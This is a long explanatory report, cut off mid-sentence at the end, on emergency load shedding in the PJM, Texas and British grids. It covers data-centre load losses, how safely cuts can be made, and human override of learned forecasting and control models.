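Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the US energy secretary in an emergency order almost any temporary change to how the grid runs. The secretary had mostly used it to keep power plants running. In January 2026, Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would also issue orders to use customers' backup generators. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) calls this a seemingly novel use and counts seven grid operators that received such orders that winter and another seven orders over the summer.

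The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued on 18 May, allowed PJM to direct backup generators at data centres and other large sites to run, but only as a last resort before or during EEA 3. It exempted generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment works and air traffic control. If PJM used this authority, it had to send the department a list of the generators within a day. The order lasted just over two days. The department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), issued during a heat wave on 3 July, had nearly the same conditions and lasted four days.

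Neither order sets a notice period. PJM's own procedure gives sites 15 minutes, because the next step is cutting off homes, as Dajewski (2026) explained to PJM's members in *Manual 13, Emergency Operations*.

The procedure also became more forceful during the year. Under PJM's January *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), utilities were to contact data centres and ask them to use backup power. By June, PJM (2026) had drafted a rule for utilities to disconnect the sites, so that their generators would start automatically. In *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026), PJM had asked that the May order "expressly allow" disconnection. The May order lets PJM call on utilities to implement it, but neither it nor the July order mentions disconnection. A utility that disconnected a site could argue that this was the only practical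 way to make the generators run. Explicit wording would still be safer, because a utility has 15 minutes to act and no time to consult its lawyers.

PJM did not use its emergency authority during Winter Storm Fern in January, and still had not used it when Hoplamazian reported in July. Conditions during the evening peak on 2 July "nearly compelled" it to act, according to the department's order of 3 July. That week, PJM told data centres to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. The Southwest Power Pool, which also had an order that summer, had not used its authority either.

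Florida may be the exception, as the American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation was used there during a cold spell in February. The Congressional Research Service wrote in October that the extent of actual use was unclear. The department could settle the question by publishing the lists it requires from grid operators.

In September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down an order under section 202(c) that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. The court held that the section covers only risks to the grid that need an immediate response from the department. An order for a few days of extreme heat, at a grid operator's request, fits that description much better than one to keep a plant open for months. But if PJM needs such orders every season, each one will be harder to call an emergency. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers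 ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* describes another such order, which ran from 13 to 16 October.

PJM has sought a more permanent arrangement, proposing to let large customers connect without bringing new generating capacity if they agreed to cut their demand ahead of emergencies. FERC rejected the proposal in October 2026, partly because it would intrude on the states' control of retail rates, but approved a register of sites that draw 50 megawatts or more. With the register, PJM should at least know where these sites are before it next has to ask them for help.

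### How Britain divides the same powers

Great Britain also combines automatic relays, control-room orders and ministerial powers, but uses the ministerial powers differently. Its grid runs at 50 hertz, and relays start to disconnect customers at 48.8 hertz, 2.4% below normal, compared with 1.2% in Texas. But Britain's relays can disconnect a much larger share of demand than those in Texas, and in England and Wales they are set to disconnect up to 60% by 47.8 hertz. They last operated on a large scale on 9 August 2019, when several generators stopped supplying the grid after a lightning strike and about a million customers lost power.

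In a sudden shortage, Britain's National Energy System Operator can instruct local network companies to lower the voltage or disconnect customers, much as PJM does. If a shortage lasts for days or weeks, ministers can use emergency powers under the Energy Act 1976 to ration electricity. The network companies then cut off groups of customers for three hours at a time on a published rota, so people can plan for their turn. The American energy secretary, by contrast, has been using emergency powers to find extra supply before anyone is cut off.

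### Where forecasts affect the decision

Relays act on the frequency they measure, so a bad forecast can't trigger them directly. It can, however, leave the grid with so little reserve that the frequency falls far enough to do so. PJM allows for some forecast error when it calculates how much reserve it needs for the next day:

reserve = forecast peak × (under-forecast error + share of generation lost to breakdowns)

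With a forecast peak of 150,000 megawatts, an under-forecast error of 2% and a breakdown rate of 3%, PJM would need 7,500 megawatts in reserve. PJM sets the error at the 80th percentile of its under-forecasts over three years, so about one under-forecast in five is larger than the formula allows for. An error of 10%, which PJM officials reported for Winter Storm Elliott, would far exceed that allowance.

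Forecasts also affect when PJM asks for emergency powers. On 17 May 2026, it expected demand of about 135,000 megawatts the next day, with 40,400 megawatts of generation out of service. That would leave less than 5,800 megawatts of reserve, below its requirement. PJM declared EEA 1 and applied for the federal order, which Wright signed the following day. The order cites an unexpected increase in demand "relative to prior forecasts" as one reason for the emergency.

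In 2026 PJM added a Capacity Advisory, which it issues when it expects available generation to come close to what it needs. Its older weather alerts depended on forecast temperatures and missed shortages on milder days when many plants were down for maintenance. The advisory only warns PJM's members and does not order anyone to cut demand.

None of these procedures lets a learned forecast trigger a cut by itself. PJM's hourly load forecast comes partly from neural networks, so a learned model may well have contributed to the figures in its application, although the application does not name the model used. People still decided to apply, sign the order and issue the warnings.

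A demand forecast that is too low could still take away one of the dispatchers' options. PJM can move data centres to backup power only if it already has a federal order, and in May it applied for one the day before it expected to need it. If the forecast had shown comfortable reserves, PJM would have had no reason to apply. If demand had then turned out much higher, dispatchers might have had to cut off homes while the data centres' generators stood idle.

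## Why the power to cut supply is itself a hazard

Load shedding can save a grid from collapse, but it can also cut people off needlessly or make a shortage worse. So far, these accidents have come from relays, fixed settings and human decisions. A learned model with authority to order cuts would use the same breakers, so it could cause the same kinds of accident, perhaps faster.

### False alarms

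Emergencies are so rare that even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a learned model checks a grid every hour for signs that it needs to shed load. The model detects both of the year's two real emergencies, but it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the remaining hours, or about 88 times a year. The model is 99% accurate, but if every alarm cuts off customers automatically, about 88 of the year's 90 cuts are mistakes.

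Operators could require a second detector to confirm the alarm before supply is cut. If the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, they will raise false alarms at the same time in only 0.01% of hours, or less than once a year. But two models that read the same frozen meter will make the same mistake. A second detector can also block a cut that the grid needs. If each detector misses one emergency in ten, and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses almost one in five.

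Another option is to connect the detector to the breakers only when reserve is low. If reserve is low for 200 hours of the year, false alarms fall to two. But if the forecast underestimates demand, the detector could be disconnected when the grid needs it.

A simple counting rule caused a false alarm in Virginia on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester, which protects a power line from voltage surges, failed, and the line's protection system repeatedly tried to reconnect the line. This led to six short circuits in 82 seconds, and each time the voltage nearby dipped for less than a tenth of a second. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, some data centres count such dips and switch to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,500 megawatts of data centre load disconnected from the grid, and about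 1,260 megawatts stayed off for hours.

The first three voltage dips lasted 0.17 seconds in total. The line's protection was clearing every fault properly, so the sites had no need to stay off the grid for hours. Re-energizing a line after a fault and counting dips are both reasonable precautions, but grid operators had not anticipated their combined effect. NERC now advises utilities to consider sensitive customers when they set the timing of attempts to re-energize a line.

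### Cutting off the wrong customers

A cut can deepen a shortage if it hits customers that the power plants depend on, as happened in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Gas-fired power stations need fuel from wells and processing plants that themselves need electricity. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) found that most of the gas production and processing sites in its survey had no protection from load shedding, usually because nobody had identified them as critical. When ERCOT ordered cuts, some of these sites lost power and gas production fell further.

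A simple formula shows how the effect can grow. Suppose a grid is short of power, and every megawatt of load that it sheds also removes k megawatts of generation by cutting off the fuel supply. The total cut it needs is:

total cut = original shortage / (1 − k)

Suppose each megawatt of load shed also takes k megawatts of generation offline. A grid that is short 10,000 megawatts then has to shed about 11,100 megawatts if k is 0.1, and 20,000 if k is 0.5. If k is 1 or more, shedding load can't close the shortage.

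Nobody knows the value of k in Texas, because ice and wind were also bringing down power lines to the gas sites during the cuts. FERC concluded only that the cuts contributed to the fall in gas production. They cannot have started it, because 60% of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems had already failed or lost output by 14 February, and ERCOT's cuts began early the next morning.

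Other cuts affected people who could not easily cope without power. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* reports that the city of Denton cut electricity to nursing homes and water pumping stations after losing its gas supply. It also reports that at least 210 people died during the storm, most of them in deaths connected to the power outages. The causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

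Britain had a milder version of the problem on 9 August 2019, when relays disconnected about a million customers, including Newcastle Airport. A report by the energy regulator Ofgem found that the relays also disconnected small generators on the same local circuits, so the grid gained less relief than it should have. If the customers on a circuit are using 10 megawatts and its solar farms are producing 12, opening the breaker leaves the grid 2 megawatts worse off. At night, when the solar farms produce nothing, opening the same breaker relieves the grid of 10 megawatts. A fixed list of circuits to disconnect therefore can't be right at every hour, and a forecast of each circuit's load and generation would help in choosing them.

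### Too much load at once

Even a cut that hits no vulnerable customers can disturb the grid if it is large and sudden. The clearest example came in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. The line's protection correctly cleared the fault within about a twentieth of a second, but nearby data centres still switched to their backup generators, which took about 3,800 megawatts of load off the grid. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such event PJM has experienced.

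The data centres' own protection equipment caused this disconnection, not an order or a learned model. But the effect on the grid was the same as if somebody had ordered all the data centres to disconnect at once.

The load disconnected in two waves, and the first helped cause the second. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a line, so utilities install capacitor banks to raise it. When the first wave removed 2,970 megawatts, the current fell but the capacitors were still connected, and the voltage rose too high. According to PJM, this prompted a second group of data centres, with a load of 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the official total.) Automatic equipment and Dominion's operators then disconnected capacitors to lower the voltage, while PJM told power plants to produce less.

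| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return of the load | most of it after several hours | within 30 minutes |

The frequency rose only slightly in 2026 because PJM belongs to the eastern grid, which has a very large amount of spinning machinery. On a smaller grid, with 150,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machinery, the same loss of load would push the frequency past 60.6 hertz in 0.8 seconds if nothing responded.

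PJM had called for a larger reduction three weeks earlier without this kind of shock. PJM (2026) expected its paid demand-reduction programmes to cut demand by about 6,113 megawatts on 2 July and 5,037 on 3 July. Customers had between 30 minutes and two hours' notice. On 3 July the first customers had to start cutting their use at noon and others at 1 p.m. and 1:30 p.m., so power plants had time to adjust.

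High voltage also limits what load shedding can do, as the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025 suggests. The voltage rose too high and generators disconnected, which raised it further and left the grid short of power. The frequency then fell, and relays automatically shed load to correct it. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reported that this could not prevent the collapse. The shedding probably made the overvoltage worse, because removing load raises the voltage. It did not start the collapse, since a large amount of generation had already disconnected, and the whole grid failed within seconds. A relay that measures only frequency cannot detect when shedding load would worsen an overvoltage. A controller that also measured voltage could disconnect capacitors at the same time as customers, or choose customers in places where the voltage was lower.

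NERC had warned of sudden load losses before the July event. Its alert of 4 May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, lists seven "Essential Actions" for utilities and grid operators. One is to work out which faults could make many data centres disconnect at the same time, and to tell grid operators how much load they could lose. Another is to set up direct communication so that control rooms can instruct the sites. The actions are not mandatory, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The data centres in Virginia disconnected 12 days before the deadline for companies to report their progress.

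FERC has given NERC until the end of 2026 to submit the first enforceable rules, which will not specify what disturbances a data centre must ride through. PJM has therefore proposed its own ride-through rules for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, to take effect in January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of such load and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030 (PJM, 2026), so the next event could be much larger.

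### Failed restoration

A cut that should last half an hour can last for days if staff can't rotate it. With 60% of the load in the rota, a continuous 5% cut leaves each group of circuits without power for two hours a day. In Texas, the cuts ranged from 14% to 28% of ERCOT's peak load and lasted almost three days. Under the same rota, a 28% cut would leave each group without power for more than 11 hours a day. But utilities found it difficult to rotate the cuts, and some people had no power for up to four days.

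The long cuts also weakened the grid's automatic protection. Relays in Texas covered circuits with about 25% of peak load, and staff had to cut some of these circuits manually after running out of others. The relays on those circuits then had nothing left to disconnect if another large plant failed. FERC recommended using relay circuits for manual cuts only as a last resort, starting with the ones that would disconnect last in an automatic cut.

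Restoring everyone at once can cause a second emergency. Suppose a group of circuits drew 1,000 megawatts before a two-hour cut on a cold night. When the power returns, every heater starts together and the group draws 1,800 megawatts. If the grid has only 1,500 megawatts available for them, staff have to cut some customers off again. They can avoid this by reconnecting half of the circuits, waiting for the homes to warm up, and then reconnecting the rest. During Winter Storm Elliott, Duke Energy's staff had to manage reconnections by hand after the company's rotation software failed.

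Large customers can complicate restoration too. In the 2024 event in Virginia, the data centres that had counted three dips stayed on backup power until their staff manually switched them back to the grid. This caused no serious problem, but NERC warns that a grid operator could struggle to keep its supply and voltage steady if such sites all reconnected at once. It recommends that utilities agree with large customers in advance on how fast they may reconnect.

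Equipment that the grid operator does not control may also fail to restart. After the 2019 power cut in Britain, network companies reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes. But dozens of electric trains had shut down automatically when the frequency fell, even though no relay had cut their supply. Some could not move until a technician arrived, and passengers were stuck for hours.

### Commands in the wrong hands

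Anyone who can send a valid command to a remote switch can use it to cut supply. Anderson and Fuloria made this argument about smart meters in *Who controls the off switch?*, when the United States and Europe were starting to install them by the million. Energy companies wanted a remote switch mainly to move non-paying customers to a prepayment tariff without visiting their homes.

Anderson and Fuloria, two computer scientists at Cambridge, imagined an attacker who takes over the central system and tells every meter to switch off. The attacker also changes the meters' cryptographic keys so they no longer accept commands from the energy company. Engineers would then have to visit millions of homes, and some people would die of cold or be electrocuted while trying to bypass their meters. A faulty software update could have much the same result.

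They propose several safeguards:

- **Shared control:** no single company can take over another company's meters, even in a rescue, without a second company or the regulator.
- **Backup keys:** a spare key, kept offline, can override a stolen one.
- **Rate limits:** the system normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day.
- **Notice:** a meter warns the customer and waits, perhaps for 14 days, before it moves to prepayment.
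- **Local override:** the customer can press a button to get a small emergency supply.

Some of these safeguards conflict. At 4,000 takeovers a day, a rival company would need 1,000 days to rescue four million customers whose supplier had lost its key. The regulator would therefore need a way to lift the limit in an emergency, and attackers would try to gain control of that too. The 14-day wait doesn't help with load shedding either, because a grid that is short of power has to cut demand immediately.

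In a shortage, Anderson and Fuloria would rather the company raise the price for customers on an interruptible tariff than use a compulsory switch. For example, the price might rise from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours. A home that used two kilowatts throughout would pay £6 instead of 60p, so most people would switch things off, but somebody on a ventilator could keep it running. This works well for shortages that operators expect hours ahead, but it can't replace relays, which have to act before anyone could read a price.

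Britain's smart meter system has since adopted forms of shared control and rate limiting. A supplier's command to disconnect a home must also pass cryptographic checks at a central communications company, which can hold back commands if a supplier sends more than a preset number. These measures make it much harder for an outsider who has stolen one supplier's key to disconnect many homes at once. They do less to stop authorised staff, or a program acting for them, from sending a mistaken command that stays within the limit.

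The same safeguards would make sense for data centres. Texas Senate Bill 6 requires many new large sites to have shutoff equipment, and a few dozen such sites can draw as much power as millions of homes. An attacker who could send all of them a false shutoff order could repeat the July event without a fault on the grid, and could time it to do the most harm.

### When planners count on the cut

A way to cut demand can become less useful as a defence once planners count it as normal supply. Suppose a grid can curtail 5,000 megawatts of demand and expects to be 2,000 short in its worst hour, which leaves 3,000 in case a power plant breaks down. If planners treat those 3,000 megawatts as spare and let demand grow by the same amount without adding supply, the worst hour will use all 5,000. If a plant breaks down during that hour, the operator will have to cut off homes.

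PJM is under pressure to go that way. Power Magazine reports that PJM's last two capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available, secured less capacity than PJM needs for reliability. The more recent one, for 2028–29, fell about 6,831 megawatts short, which is more than the 6,113 megawatts PJM expected from all of its paid demand reductions on 2 July. Those reductions may also be smaller than planned. During Winter Storm Elliott, the actual reduction was less than half of PJM's first estimate. If only half of the expected reduction had been delivered on 2 July, PJM would have had about 3,000 megawatts less than it was counting on.

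Curtailment is also becoming a standard condition of connecting to the grid. FERC rejected one such proposal from PJM in October, but Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that six grid operators, including PJM, have filed rules on how often large customers may have to cut back. For a customer that can pause its computing, this may be worth accepting in return for a faster connection. The danger is that grid operators will count on the same megawatts for both ordinary hot days and sudden breakdowns.

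Frequent use of emergency powers is a warning sign. In *The October Tell*, kilovar1959, an independent blogger on the grid, counts seven events in six different months of 2026 for which PJM needed a federal emergency order, and writes, "That's no longer an emergency order; that's a procedure." The count shows how often PJM expected to run short, not how often it cut anyone off. The October order allowed PJM to use customers' backup generators, but PJM never needed them.

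### What happens without load shedding

Despite these dangers, a grid that could not shed load would be far more dangerous. If demand exceeds supply and nothing else can close the gap, the frequency keeps falling until power plants disconnect to protect themselves, and then everyone loses power. Most power plants need electricity to start, so engineers have to restart the grid piece by piece from the few that don't. This can take days, or weeks if equipment is damaged.

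Texas came close to this early on 15 February 2021. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and ERCOT has said that many more plants could have disconnected after nine. FERC criticised much of Texas's preparation but concluded that ERCOT's operators were right to shed load. Britain's relays also served their main purpose in 2019, cutting off about 5% of demand while the rest of the country kept its power.

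Even a small risk of collapse can justify a cut. Suppose that shedding 5% of the load for two hours would prevent a 24-hour blackout of the whole grid. The average customer would lose 0.1 hours of supply in the cut and 24 hours in the blackout. By this measure, the cut is worthwhile whenever the chance of a blackout without it is above about 0.4%.

By the same arithmetic, even the detector with 88 false alarms a year could reduce the total time without power. If both real emergencies would otherwise have ended in a blackout, its 90 cuts would leave the average customer without power for nine hours a year but prevent 48 hours of blackout. This helps to explain why engineers accept relays that nobody can veto. But false alarms would account for 8.8 of those nine hours, and a better detector could avoid most of them. The calculation also assumes that every hour without power is equally harmful,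 whoever loses it, and that the cuts do not reduce generation, neither of which was true in Texas.

### Limits on size, speed, targets and duration

A grid operator could cap each supply cut at the measured shortage and require a second person to approve any cut above a set amount, such as 500 megawatts. A faulty program or a stolen password could then do only limited damage before someone else had to agree. The limit should apply to the total over several minutes, because otherwise a program could send ten orders of 499 megawatts without approval. If a learned model proposes the cuts, the limit has to be in separate software that the model can't change.

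Past events can help operators decide how fast to remove load. PJM took about nine minutes to bring its grid back within limits after losing 3,800 megawatts in July, or roughly 400 megawatts a minute. A planned curtailment at that pace would probably have caused little disturbance, although the right figure depends on which plants are running. Relays need an exemption from any such speed limit because they have to act in a fraction of a second. As a safeguard, they should cut load in stages and stop as soon as the frequency recovers.

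Lengthening the list of protected customers isn't enough to protect the right ones, because every protected circuit leaves fewer to share the cuts. If a grid has to shed 20% of its load and 60% is in the rota, each group is without power a third of the time. If the protected list grows until only 50% is in the rota, that rises to 40% of the time. It is better to give priority to sites whose loss would endanger lives or reduce the power supply, and to install backup power at the others that need it. FERC recommended protecting critical gas sites from load shedding. It also recommended barring grid operators from counting on those sites for paid demand reductions, because these would cut off the same fuel.

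The simplest way to limit how long a cut lasts is to give it an expiry time. If each of the 88 false alarms cut customers off for two hours, the total would be 176 hours a year. Having every cut lapse after ten minutes unless a person confirmed it would reduce that to about 15 hours. But reconnecting customers automatically would be dangerous if the alarm was real and the grid was still short of power. The breakers should close by themselves only if frequency, voltage and reserve are all back to normal, and then only a few circuits at a time. Otherwise, the control room has to decide whether to reconnect customers.

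## Human override and its limits

Overriding a learned model helps only if the dispatcher can finish before the model's mistake causes harm. On a power grid, the dispatcher may have hours or only about a second.

### A time budget for override

An override has five steps. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action worked. The equipment also needs time to respond, so an override can succeed only if:

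time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + equipment response < time until harm

Confirmation comes afterwards, but ideally early enough to allow a second attempt.

Suppose a dispatcher takes two minutes to notice a bad forecast, five to diagnose it, two to decide and one to enter a correction, for a total of ten minutes. If the grid will run short at 6 p.m. and the spare plant needs 30 minutes to start, the first sign of trouble has to appear by 5:20 p.m. The table applies the same ten minutes to three tasks.

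| Task | Time until harm | What a ten-minute override can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast made at 2 p.m. for the next day | 10 hours or more | Correct the forecast and start more plants |
| Five-minute dispatch | Minutes | Correct the third instruction, after two wrong ones have gone out |
| Frequency collapse | About a second | Nothing |

People can make real decisions about the first task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool for this task that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and leaves the choice entirely to them.

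Five-minute dispatch produces 288 sets of instructions a day, too many for anyone to check one by one. Dispatchers can still watch for trends, correct the forecast behind the instructions, or tighten the limits the software must stay within.

People can control the response to a frequency collapse only by setting rules beforehand. On the example grid that lost 2,500 megawatts, relays would start to disconnect ordinary customers after 1.4 seconds. Engineers choose the frequency at which the relays act, how much load each stage cuts and which circuits it includes. If a learned controller made the cuts instead, engineers could also cap their size and decide in advance when a runtime monitor should replace the controller with ordinary relays.

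A veto period can give people less control than it seems to. If a model acts after 60 seconds unless somebody objects, and diagnosing the problem takes five minutes, the dispatcher has to accept or reject the action without knowing whether it is right. Rejecting it is sensible if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a train waiting at a signal, but on a grid that is running out of power, doing nothing may be more dangerous than acting.

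### The alarm failure of 2003

Even with an hour to carry out a ten-minute override, operators won't act if they don't know that one is needed. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. It gave no sign that it had failed, so staff took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring operators phoned with questions about the lines, but FirstEnergy's dispatchers trusted their own screens. They didn't realise that their computer system was faulty until about 3:42.

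At 4:05 a fourth major line disconnected. Within minutes the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The joint US–Canadian investigation concluded that shedding about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the authority to do this and an hour to act after losing the first line, but for more than half of that hour they did not know there was an emergency.

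The company's computer technicians knew that a server had failed and restarted it, but they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. As a simple safeguard, the alarm system can send a test message every minute to a separate device that sounds if the messages stop.

A learned forecasting model can keep producing plausible numbers from bad data, and this safeguard would miss that failure. The January edition of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) describes how compromised readings from a single battery site distorted the real-time demand forecast for a whole grid area. To catch such a failure, an operator needs a separate check on the model's inputs as well as proof that the model is running.

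### What an operator needs to see to correct a forecast

Once dispatchers notice an error, they have to find its source, and a single number for a whole region does little to help them. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, worked on this problem with the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose grid serves about 42 million people. They used nearly four years of hourly load data from MISO's 37 utility areas. For one unnamed utility, they also had the load at each of its more than 100 buses.

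They argue that an operator needs a model simple enough to understand, a breakdown of what each input added to the forecast, and an estimate of how uncertain the forecast is in the current situation. Their model adds up separate parts for the long-term trend, the regular daily, weekly and yearly patterns, holidays, the last 15 days of load, and the forecast temperature. If the total looks too high, the operator can check whether the temperature part is responsible.

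Even with this clarity, the model was at least as accurate as competing models. Its average error across the utility areas was 4.21%, against 5.53% for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. But because it only adds its parts together, it cannot account for a hot Tuesday raising load more than an equally hot Sunday.

Forecasts for individual buses help most when part of the grid has changed. Suppose the forecast for a utility is 900 megawatts, and a hurricane has disconnected three buses that were forecast to draw 30, 20 and 10 megawatts. The operator can subtract 60 to get 840. If half the customers on the smallest bus still have power, the operator subtracts 55 instead. Without these forecasts, the operator has to estimate each bus's load from its past share of the regional total. In tests by Triebe and colleagues, the average error of forecasts made from past shares was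 about 20 times that of direct forecasts.

A single correction applied across a region can also be wrong everywhere in it. In the first weeks of a pandemic lockdown, weekday demand rises in residential districts and falls around offices. The operator needs to raise the forecasts for buses in the residential districts and lower them for buses near offices, so an average correction would be wrong for both.

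An accurate forecast of the regional total can hide growing errors at individual buses. In one example week, the utility's total error shrank around noon on Friday while the errors at its buses grew, because the error at one large bus changed direction and cancelled out the others. A dispatcher watching only the total would have thought the forecast was improving. The lines to each bus still have to carry the actual load, and the total will be wrong again as soon as the errors stop cancelling.

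Nobody can study 100 forecasts during an emergency, so Triebe and colleagues suggest keeping the regional forecast on the main screen and ranking the buses by how much they contribute to the largest errors. Their study measured forecast accuracy, so it is not yet known whether these displays help dispatchers make better corrections.

### Manual corrections in California

California's grid operator, CAISO, publishes unusually detailed figures on how often people change its forecasts. Its dispatchers can raise or lower the load forecast in the market software, an adjustment CAISO calls load conformance. They do this to correct errors and to have extra capacity ready in case demand rises quickly.

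Dispatchers' corrections to the demand forecast became much larger in 2017, during the steep morning and evening rises in demand that solar power does not cover. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring (2026), in its *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance*, calls CAISO an outlier among western grid operators for the size and frequency of its corrections in the 15-minute market. Between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, dispatchers added an average of about 1,400 megawatts to the forecast in that market, but only about 430 in the 5-minute market that follows it. This difference of about 970 megawatts helped push prices in the 15-minute market above those in the 5-minute market.

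Some of the largest corrections had an obvious cause. Dispatchers added 2,500 megawatts or more around midday on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low, and made other very large corrections during a record heat wave in late May. The corrections they made every evening, which averaged 1,400 megawatts, look more like a standing safety margin.

In late December 2025, CAISO began a pilot programme to deal with the causes of the corrections. The figures below come from CAISO's *Market performance update* (2026) and the April edition of its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026).

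| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correction in peak hours, January and February | 1,400 MW | 50 MW |
| Share of the time that dispatchers used corrections, January | 28% | 1.3% |

The 15-minute and 5-minute markets also agreed better on how much power to move between regions. But CAISO describes the winter as relatively quiet, and the pilot ended in early March, so it did not test whether dispatchers could manage without the corrections on a hot summer evening. The figures also don't show whether the old corrections were unnecessary or whether CAISO had fixed the problems behind them. According to CAISO's *Extended Day Ahead Market EDAM Performance* (2026), a market participant has asked for more analysis of what drives the corrections, and CAISO is considering the request.

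CAISO still corrects its day-ahead forecast, under conditions it wrote down in advance. The July edition of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reports corrections of up to 810 megawatts in 19 hours on 11 and 12 June. Since May, CAISO has also bought a separate reserve to cover errors in the day-ahead forecast. It is better to hold a safety margin in this reserve than to build it into the forecast, because everyone can see how large the reserve is and what it costs.

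A correction makes a forecast more accurate only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the original error. If a forecast is 1,000 megawatts too low, adding 1,400 leaves it 400 too high, which is an improvement. Adding 2,500 leaves it 1,500 too high.

The best-known research on when people meet this test comes from business. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. They found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, small ones often made it worse, and reductions helped more than increases. A likely reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific that the model doesn't. Electricity demand may differ, but a dispatcher who knows that a factory has closed for the day is in a similar position, unlike one who raises the forecast slightly every evening out of habit.

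### How often people accept wrong advice

Most recent experiments on AI advice took place outside control rooms. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt with grid operators, a pilot with one participant intended mainly to test ways of measuring trust and workload.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was right. They accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the right advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right in only 63.9% of trials, less often than if they had always followed the AI. More detailed displays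 changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

In an aircraft-identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Because those totals include trials with right advice, the figures can't be compared directly with the 61%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when an automated system gives no warning, which was the problem in 2003.

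People seem to do better if they form their own view first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws on ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a person's initial judgement, the person rejected it in 80% of cases. The study also tested a method in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The second person rejected wrong AI answers in only 47% of cases, but the method was still more accurate overall, partly because such wrong answers were uncommon. How often people catch a model's mistakes is therefore a poor measure by itself, because they may also reject good advice.

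Experienced operators may well be better judges than the people in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) came closer to a real control room, with a simulated formaldehyde plant and four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support. But the participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and the experiment compared different kinds of support. To find out how often their own staff accept wrong advice, grid operators will have to test them by mixing realistic mistakes into a simulator session.

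### Workload and loss of skill

Dispatchers have the least time to check a model's advice when the network is in trouble. German rail dispatchers receive recommendations from an automated assistant in a separate window, then have to find the affected trains in their main control system. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) reports that recommendations go unused as a result, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts between trains. The developers plan to show each recommendation in the main system, next to the trains it affects.

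A better display saves time, but a dispatcher can still check only so many recommendations an hour. If each check takes two minutes, 30 recommendations fill the hour. If more arrive, the dispatcher has to accept or ignore some without checking them, even if the procedures require a check.

Reliable automation creates a different problem, because people get little practice at working without it. If a model needs correcting six times a year and six crews share the shifts, each crew will deal with about one failure a year, and some people will miss it through illness or holiday. NERC has raised loss of skill as a concern about AI in control rooms. In California's pilot, dispatchers corrected the forecast for about 208 hours in January 2025 and about 10 hours in January 2026. Fewer needless corrections are welcome, but dispatchers then need another way to practise.

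Control room staff could lose their knowledge of when to trust each tool and how to work around its faults. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2025), this knowledge keeps British air traffic controllers' work safe even though their tools are not fully dependable. They gain it by using the tools every day and comparing notes with colleagues. A control room could preserve such knowledge by running some quiet shifts on the fallback method and having staff discuss each failure afterwards.

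### The cost of a wrong override

Overriding a model that is right can also do harm. The dispatcher has to compare two costs, and should override if the chance that the model is wrong is higher than:

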